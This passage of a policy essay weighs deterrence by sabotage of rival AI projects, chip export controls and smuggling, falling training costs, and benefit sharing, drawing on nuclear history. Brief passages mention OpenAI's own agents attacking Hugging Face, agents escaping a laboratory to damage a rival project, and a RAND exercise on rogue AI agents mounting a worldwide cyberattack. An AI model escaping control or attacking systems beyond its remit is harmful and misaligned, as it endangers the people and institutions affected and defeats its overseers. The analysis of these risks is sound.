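Small steps early on give the other government a chance to back down. To keep the regime stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would not kill many civilians, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary use of AI. They also want neither side to protect its projects so heavily that the other could no longer reach them.

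That last condition conflicts with the heavily guarded project that Aschenbrenner wants. Under MAIM, Beijing could treat such a project as evidence that Washington was about to try for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a crash project for superintelligence because they think satellites would reveal its enormous site and China would not wait passively for the United States to set terms. In their view, a state that seeks a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". The project could beat China and keep its AI under control, but they think the typical result would be severe escalation and the worst would be human extinction. They still want the United States to compete in AI and to keep chips from terrorists and hostile states.

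### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and ask whether AI has them.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Whether it holds for AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | No, because progress comes in small steps |
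| Clear warning of an attack | No, because rivals can hide projects or misjudge them |
| Certainty about who attacked | No, because AI can imitate another state's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unknown |
| Retaliation that works | Unknown |
| Weapons that stay under control | Doubtful |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that several of these comparisons are misplaced, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. They argue that a government that intends to act first doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who did it.

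They are right about retaliation, but attribution still matters because the victim of sabotage has to decide whom to blame. OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and damaged a national project, officials might well suspect China first.

The critics have a stronger case on red lines and visibility. Hendrycks's main red line is the "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expects this stage to last months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. David Abecassis answers in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the recursion might go too fast, and that this stage is about the last point at which anyone could react. The share of research that AI does will also rise smoothly, so a government could approach the line without taking any single step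 that justified an attack. A more general model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, whatever its developer meant it for.

Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will force rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, a government would have to threaten targets other than dangerous AI projects, which he thinks states would resist as blackmail.

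Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague red lines can still deter. They give the example of the United States, which has hinted that a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly where the line is. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a recursion, unlike a national blackout, could happen inside a data centre without any change visible from outside.

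Analysts disagree about how well a rival could see inside the project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the three authors admit, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that American security probably can't stop China from following technical work inside American projects. If so, the leaks that Aschenbrenner wants to close may be calming Beijing, since a government has less reason to assume the worst when it can see how far ahead its rival is.

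### Whether sabotage would stop a project or deter one

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow AI development. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is the best-known case of successful cyber-sabotage, and by his estimate it damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. A similar attack on AI chips would face several kinds of chip owned by different companies, and operators could switch off the power once they saw it.

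Delaying the leader may not be enough for a rival that is behind. Suppose the American project needs 12 months to automate AI research and the Chinese project needs 19. Chinese sabotage would have to lengthen the American schedule by 58 per cent just to bring the two level, even if the Americans did nothing to the Chinese project in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They add that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. China could do this by blockading Taiwan, though a blockade would badly hurt its own economy and might start the war that sabotage was meant to avoid.

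In the first detailed critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that sabotage on this scale was possible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against today's scattered industry. A national project would make sabotage much easier by gathering the best chips and researchers at a few sites. Washington could spread the work out again for safety, but it would lose some of the speed gained by pooling the chips.

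Even an effective threat of sabotage might not deter a government from continuing its project. The three RAND researchers noted that giving up the project means losing it for certain, which is about the worst that sabotage could do, so the government might as well carry on and hope. As with cheating on a treaty, a large enough prize justifies a bid that will probably fail. Sabotage would therefore have to be extremely reliable, or the saboteur would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Abecassis thinks the deterrence regime would drift towards the second option and become much more dangerous, because it would involve threats against the rest of the country.

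Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it failed to prevent the race. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods than a recursion. If it refused every request for inspection, the others would at least learn what kind of rival they faced. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow the race, but it concedes much of the claim that MAIM would deter states from racing.

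A saboteur must also be willing to face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which Washington promises massive retaliation for sabotage, protects its data centres, and makes its progress hard to judge. They consider it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible. In the worked example, this would make attacking more dangerous for the rival and leave it less sure of what it faced.

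### Whether threats would make the race more or less stable

The RAND researchers' most serious objection is that each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence itself causes this instability. They argue that states would spy, worry and prepare to strike with or without a doctrine for it, so it is better to agree on an escalation ladder and discuss red lines.

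A doctrine of striking rival AI projects may prevent misunderstandings between governments that were already likely to strike, but it may also persuade other governments that striking is normal. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world now regards training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja want a bid for superintelligence to count as an act of war. If they succeed, officials who oppose a strike will find it harder to win the argument.

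Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends spreading out and protecting data centres, investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and preparing society for accidents and misuse. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which puts avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

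Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving through many small advances, in some fields long before others, so that no government ever faces sudden defeat. This matches the case in the worked example where the rival's chances fall by five points a year and the leader can offer it enough to keep it from attacking. If progress is abrupt, a promise not to attack would do little to restrain a rival when the danger was greatest, and a frightened rival would see the protected data centres as preparation for a bid to dominate. Mazarr would have governments protect their data centres, while MAIM would have them leave the same buildings open to attack, and which is safer depends largely on the speed of the intelligence explosion.

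### The attacker might be the leader

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Hendrycks and colleagues are near one extreme and expect sabotage as a matter of course. Burdette and Demelash (2025) are near the other. In their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they apply the political conditions that push states towards preventive war to three AGI scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

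The arithmetic of the commitment problem supports this second finding. Suppose the leader has the technology and would win a war now with a probability of 0.9, but expects its rival to catch up next year and make the odds even. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 4.5 to the leader, even at the cost of a nuclear war, while it can't count on more than 1 from peace. A rival facing the same cost stayed at peace, but a leader with a monopoly has a better chance of winning and has proof that the technology works, which a rival looking at someone else's unfinished project lacks.

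This is awkward for the American plan, which later requires the winner to stop others from building. At least one American analyst has suggested that Washington should, in some circumstances, consider strikes on Chinese data centres before China develops AGI. Debates about a Chinese first strike can therefore miss the danger of a strike by the state that has just won, which might have the most to lose from delay.

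Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. According to IAPS, influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. That scepticism lowers the risk of an early attack, but if it turned out to be wrong, Beijing might discover its mistake very late and have little time to respond calmly.

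Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI that the working paper presents AI policy experts with a dilemma. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet will leave leaders unprepared. Clark does not think the case for informing leaders is airtight. Informing them is probably still right, because companies and intelligence agencies will tell governments about powerful AI anyway, and a leader who learns about it gradually is less likely to panic.

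### What states did about other people's bombs

States have often discussed preventive attacks on nuclear rivals but have rarely carried them out. American officials were still debating preventive war against the Soviet Union well after Russell had proposed coercion. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and roughly 170 in 1949, too few to be sure of a quick victory. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would probably not make Moscow surrender. Eisenhower's administration considered the question again and rejected preventive war in official policy. In the terms of the model, the Americans knew that their advantage was shrinking but never thought that war would be easy.

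China's nuclear programme is the closer parallel to AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Khrushchev about stopping it and got no encouragement. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

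The Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1969, after fighting on its border with China. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. By then China had tested several bombs but had few ways of delivering them to Soviet cities. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the Americans had made clear that they disapproved. This is probably the best evidence that even a small and vulnerable arsenal can deter a much stronger neighbour from attacking.

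States have attacked nuclear programmes mainly when the target had no bomb and could do little to retaliate. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq moved to a larger and better hidden effort. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Osirak raid led Saddam Hussein to commit to a weapons programme that had until then been tentative. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large Iraqi enrichment programme that foreign intelligence had mostly missed.

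Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran then restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. The United States was at war with Iran again within a year. If these events are a guide, a state that sabotaged an AI project might lose much of its ability to see what the target did next. A government that had lost its main training site might disperse and hide its chips, and its software would be easier to hide than uranium.

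A state without nuclear weapons can still make attacking it too dangerous. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to strike North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but it feared a war that would devastate South Korea and settled for an agreement instead.

In 2010, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analyzed the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks and plans for attack were more likely when the two countries had fought before, their foreign policies differed sharply, or the country seeking the bomb was very autocratic. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

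Relations between the United States and China fit part of that description. The two armies fought in Korea, their interests clash over Taiwan, and many Americans see China's political system as a reason to fear its power. But the study covers programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether a threatened state would attack a nuclear power. The historical record may also be missing plans that governments never wrote down or have kept secret.

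Two recent attacks show that the old limits on what states will attack have weakened. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used smuggled drones to destroy nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Both attacks happened during existing wars, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would start one, but they show that data centres have become military targets and that a nuclear arsenal does not protect everything its owner values.

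### What war games have found

Abecassis writes that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even bombing stopped AI development altogether, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited. Even after 20 independent games without a halt, the true rate of halts could be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

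A 2024 review of *Intelligence Rising* by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games run over four years, in which teams acted as governments and AI companies. Races tended to be destabilising, and unexpected crises often changed their course. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and then struggled to make them hold, roughly as the commitment problem predicts.

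The design of these games limits what anyone can learn from them about a first strike. Facilitators decide how much damage a cyberattack does, so if sabotage only slows progress in a game, that may just reflect their opinion. Players also know that the game is about superintelligence, which removes the doubt that might keep a real government from acting. A Western researcher playing the Chinese leadership brings Western ideas about what it wants. Players' lives are also not at risk if they misjudge a nuclear threat.

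RAND's *Infinite Potential* series includes a more formal exercise on a related problem. Participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. The exercise did not test whether a rival would strike first, since the attackers were AI agents, but officials in a real crisis might have to work out at the same time who was behind an attack and whether a rival would strike first.

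## Enforcing nonproliferation and making promised benefits credible

If the project succeeded, the winner would have to keep everyone else from repeating it. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposes offering other countries shared benefits in return for restraint. The winner would then have to catch countries that cheated and convince the others that it would keep sharing. If it could catch every cheater, other countries would need less persuading to comply, but the winner would also have less reason to keep sharing.

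Writers who call for nonproliferation disagree about whom it should restrict. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states, an aim China could share. Aschenbrenner's proposed regime would restrict China too, so China would have much less reason to help enforce it.

### What the winner would have to find

Chips are the easiest thing to control, because only a few companies can make the best ones and they have to be shipped. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the buyer and any later transfer. Officials would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and inspectors would check that owners had scrapped the old ones.

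Uranium is easier to police than chips, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure stays about the same from one decade to the next because it depends on physics, whereas the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve. AI chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe (2024) concedes in *Chips for Peace*. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips therefore still has to learn what they are computing, while 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium in an undeclared building is a violation in itself.

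Data centres are visible if they are big enough. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, which is plausible for a site of this size. A site with 1,000 chips, however, would draw no more power than an ordinary factory. O'Keefe hopes that mechanisms built into the chips could prove how they have been used without revealing secrets. Nobody yet knows whether such mechanisms would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

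Inspectors have almost no chance of finding stolen weights, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Safeguards therefore have to prevent the theft, but American law has recently become looser. In November 2026, the Commerce Department removed the Biden administration's export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government had never enforced the control, and it can still issue an order to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June.

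Knowledge is the hardest thing to contain. In 1975 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan left a Dutch engineering firm with designs for uranium centrifuges. Pakistan used them for its bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The buyers still needed special materials and years of work, which gave other governments something to intercept. Once AI methods have spread, the main thing left to intercept is computing power.

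### How the chip controls have worked

The American controls on chip exports are the closest thing to a test of AI nonproliferation. They began in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), and the US government has changed them repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip sales almost everywhere. The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 it also stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, then reversed that decision in July.

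In 2026 the administration let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy* reports that Chinese regulators then kept the chips out to protect their own industry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended keeping a system of country tiers. It warned that very tight controls would cut American companies off from major markets, and that largely dropping controls outside China would let large-scale smuggling continue.

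The smuggling is already large. US prosecutors have brought roughly six cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In one, a ring in Texas allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips worth $160 million. In another, employees of the server maker Super Micro allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. GZERO Media values the servers in that case at $510 million, while The Korea Times reports "billions of dollars" in what seems to be the same case. In August 2026, Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers into China, or about 600 chips if each server held the usual eight.

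Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their best guess. At about $30,000 a chip, the Texas ring's $160 million would have bought some 5,000, or less than 4 per cent of their best guess. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He had previously insisted that the servers were too big to smuggle.

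Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how they use them and to accept inspections, but GZERO Media reports that the inspectors are often local salespeople, who have a reason to want the sale. Nvidia has since promised a tracking tool for some data centres abroad and three new compliance and security officers. Once a chip is inside China, local law allows vendors to sell it openly. The nuclear regime was very different, because Moscow helped to keep the bomb from spreading.

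Chinese companies could also use the best chips legally without importing them, because the controls covered where a chip went, not who used it. They lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, The Korea Times reports, citing S&P Global. The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set limit of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

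The rule reaches further than earlier controls. It covers chips already in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exporters must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers' owners as a warning sign. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for American companies, and Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Much still depends on whether data centre operators in places like Johor can tell when a customer is a front for someone else.

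The US government's own approvals of chip sales may matter more than any of this. The Korea Times reports that American chipmakers received permission to sell about 880,000 chips, including the H200, to Chinese buyers. That is about six times the best guess for smuggling in 2024, and nearly 1,200 times the amount of computing that a Chinese company may now rent abroad without a licence. The approved chips may not have been delivered, but if they stayed out of China, that was largely because Beijing refused them. A nonproliferation regime can hardly depend on the target's industrial policy to keep chips out, or on an enforcer that takes a quarter of the revenue from sales to the target.

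The controls have still helped preserve the American lead in computing power. The Straits Times cites experts who say Nvidia's chips give faster results than Chinese ones, which need more power and cost more to use. Such controls can help a leader stay ahead, but the single-state plan requires that rivals be unable to build superintelligence at all.

### What falling training costs do to a threshold

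Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continues, a limit on computing power delays a rival without stopping it. A country with 1/*R* of the leader's computing power, and the same algorithms, reaches a given capability later than the leader by about

8 × log₂ *R* months.

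For a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the delay is about 27 months, and for one with a hundredth it is about 53 months. Rising budgets and better chips would shorten the delay, and a stolen or published model would end it immediately.

The threshold in the November rule shows how quickly a fixed limit becomes outdated. Suppose 750 H100s each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of full speed. Training GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022, would have taken them more than two years. If the computation needed for the same performance halves every eight months, it falls to one sixty-fourth after four years, and the training takes about 12 days. GPT-4 is not very dangerous now, but the same arithmetic would apply to the first model that is. To keep that model out of reach for four years, officials would have to lower the threshold from 750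 chips to about 12, which is fewer than two servers, and inspectors would by then be visiting universities and ordinary businesses.

The delay may still be valuable. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that developers with the most computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and so have time to prepare before others can reproduce them. A winner could use a few years to harden software and stockpile vaccines. This works if defences can eventually keep up, but Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to stay easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, the winner would have to keep tightening its control of ordinary computing, which would take far more cooperation from other governments than the chip controls have had.

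### What the winner could share

Other governments are more likely to cooperate if they get something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit that a leading state could share. The first is the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, training methods and skilled people. The second is access to finished models, through an app, a paid remote service or a download. The third is money, which the state could provide by increasing foreign aid, paying into a global fund, or buying shares in AI companies and distributing the dividends.

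O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a bargain among states called "Chips for Peace". Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, especially with the Global South, and work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. They would expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and models. The United States and its allies would lead the scheme, and O'Keefe expects them to need procedures that restrain their most powerful member. He thinks a government finds it harder to regulate its own project than someone else's, so the scheme would work best if private companies did most of the development, which would not be the case under a national project.

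CNAS (2025) saw sharing as a way to reduce the need for enforcement. It advised Washington to help other countries get useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for frontier computing of their own. That might satisfy a government that wants better hospitals or tax collection, but not one that wants an AI system nobody else can switch off.

Some kinds of sharing would spread the capability that the winner wants to contain. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and follower, and so tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. These forms of sharing compare roughly as follows.

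| What the winner shares | Can the winner take it back? | Does it spread the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through a remote service | Yes, at any moment | Little |
| Rented computing power | Yes | Somewhat, unless the owner monitors it |
| Money | It can stop future payments | Little |
| Finished discoveries, such as the recipe for a medicine | No | Little |
| Chips | Only with a lock built in | Yes |
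| Model weights | No | Yes |

Remote access, rented computing and future payments are fairly safe for the winner to share, but it can withdraw them whenever it changes its mind. Chips and model weights are much more credible benefits because the recipient keeps them, but they are also what the winner least wants to hand over. The winner can't take back a finished discovery, such as a vaccine recipe, once it is published. A country might value such discoveries less than a working AI system, though, and would have to rely on the winner for the next one.

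Access to a model is also worth less in a poor country. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling fast, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warned in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI's present course could shut billions of people out of its benefits. For many governments the most useful offer would be power lines and internet cables, which would also be hard to take back and would do little to spread dangerous AI.

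Sharing can also be a form of pressure. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The leader could also share generously until another country's schools, hospitals and ministries depended on its models, then threaten to cut them off. Either way, the recipient might end up worse off than if nobody had offered to share anything.

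### Why the winner might stop paying

Suppose a country is deciding whether to give up its own programme. The programme would be worth *V* if it succeeded. The chance that the winner stops it is *e*, and the penalty would then be *P*, so refusing the deal is worth (1 − *e*)*V* − *eP* on average. Accepting is worth *qB*, where *B* is the promised benefit and *q* is the country's trust, meaning the chance it gives the winner of keeping its word. The country accepts if

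*qB* ≥ (1 − *e*)*V* − *eP*.

With *B* = 10, *V* = 6 and *P* = 2, the trust it needs falls quickly as enforcement improves.

| Chance of being stopped (*e*) | Trust needed (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

Good enforcement can therefore make up for a poor reputation. At *e* = 0.75 the country gives up its programme even if it expects to receive nothing. But the winner can work this out too, and will see that it no longer has to deliver the promised benefits. Suppose the country's trust falls as enforcement rises, so that *q* = 1 − *e*. It still accepts the deal at every level of enforcement, but its expected benefit drops from 10 to 5 when *e* is 0.5, and to 2.5 when *e* is 0.75. The regime would look successful from outside because nobody was building dangerous AI, even though the bargain that was supposed to justify it had mostly disappeared.

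Sharing technology that would help a secret programme makes the deal harder to sustain. If the winner hands over chips that would raise the value of such a programme from 6 to 9, the trust needed to keep the country in the deal at *e* = 0.5 rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

A nuclear-armed rival is a much harder case than a small country. Suppose China values its own programme at 30 and thinks the United States has only a one in ten chance of stopping it. Refusing is then worth 26.8, so China would turn down a benefit of 10 even if it fully trusted the United States to deliver it. Aschenbrenner would wait to make the offer until China knew it could not win, which would lower *V*, the value China places on its programme. If *V* fell to 6, China would accept only if it saw at least a 52% chance that the United States would keep its promise once nobody could force it to. Dennis and colleagues think a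 dominant United States might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them, but expect this to be politically harder and riskier for security than sharing with anyone else.

The record of foreign aid gives little reason for confidence that a winner would share its benefits out of generosity. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, and Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. No international court can make a government pay. A winner might still keep its word because its citizens insisted, or because it wanted to be seen as a country that keeps promises. These motives are real, but they depend on who governs the winner, which can change at an election.

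The promise would be more credible if the winner stood to lose something by breaking it. The winner could pay in advance, but money held abroad can be frozen, as Western governments did with roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. The countries could proceed in small steps, with each side able to go back until the other had done its part. China, for example, would halt its programme without dismantling it. That works only while going back is still possible. Or the winner could give other governments a share in decisions about the AI. This would be the strongest assurance, but the winner would no longer be the only state in control.

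Penalties can also come from many countries at once. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal under which a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. Each member would then have its own reason to enforce the rules. This would work far better against small states than against the winner, because every other state needs the winner's products.

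### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The nuclear bargain began with something close to Aschenbrenner's offer. After Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, the United States and other suppliers provided countries around the world with research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. Recipients did not always keep those promises. Canada supplied India with the CIRUS reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

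The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that this was part of a wider pattern. He analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists raised the risk. In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked at the IAEA's technical assistance programme, which was supposed to reward countries for not seeking nuclear weapons. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to seek them.

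Both findings could arise partly because governments that already wanted a bomb asked for more help. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, argued in 2017 that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to weapons, because they attract inspectors and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers measured different things, since a country learns much less from running a power station on foreign fuel than from running its own fuel plant. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use. The nearest equivalent in AI is renting out access to a model, which lets customers use the model while the supplier keeps control of it.

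The main bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, has worked much better than people expected at the time. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Washington and Moscow have cut their arsenals greatly since the 1980s. None of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises has given up its weapons, but most other members have stayed in the treaty.

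One reason is that each member gains when its neighbours also hold back, which the formula above leaves out. If a country's refusal would make its neighbours restart their own programmes, and avoiding that is worth 3 to it, the trust it needs at *e* = 0 falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The same reasoning might apply to AI for governments that fear a neighbour's cyberweapons or a terrorist's virus, but it would apply less to those that mainly fear the winner.

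Sanctions also helped, mostly by deterrence. Miller argued in 2014 that American sanctions had rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but that since the late 1970s the threat of them had kept countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The United States had already used such pressure in the mid-1970s to make South Korea, which relied on American troops and loans, drop its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea had much less to lose and built a bomb. If the United States won the AI race, it could probably deter its allies and trading partners in the same way, but China depends on it much less than South Korea did.

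The enforcer also has to want to enforce nonproliferation. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its uranium enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress suspended the sanctions and approved a large aid package. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Governments that consider giving up an AI programme will know that promises to countries that gave up weapons or accepted limits have a poor record. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, although it had never had full control of them, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.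 In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

India's experience after its 1974 nuclear test suggests that having other suppliers made some nuclear promises easier to rely on. The United States had agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station near Bombay, but stopped because of a law Congress passed in 1978. France took over the supply in 1982, and the station kept running. During the Cold War, a country that lost one supplier could often find another, sometimes in the opposing camp, which gave each supplier a reason to be reliable. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to face similar competition from Chinese offers with fewer conditions. If one state won the AI race outright, there might be no second supplier.

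## Whether one state's dominance could last or only lead to another order

A state that won the race and kept dangerous AI out of everyone else's hands would have to continue doing so for as long as anyone else could build it. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have argued about how long one dominant state, or hegemon, can keep order and whether order needs a hegemon at all.

### Why order might need one dominant state

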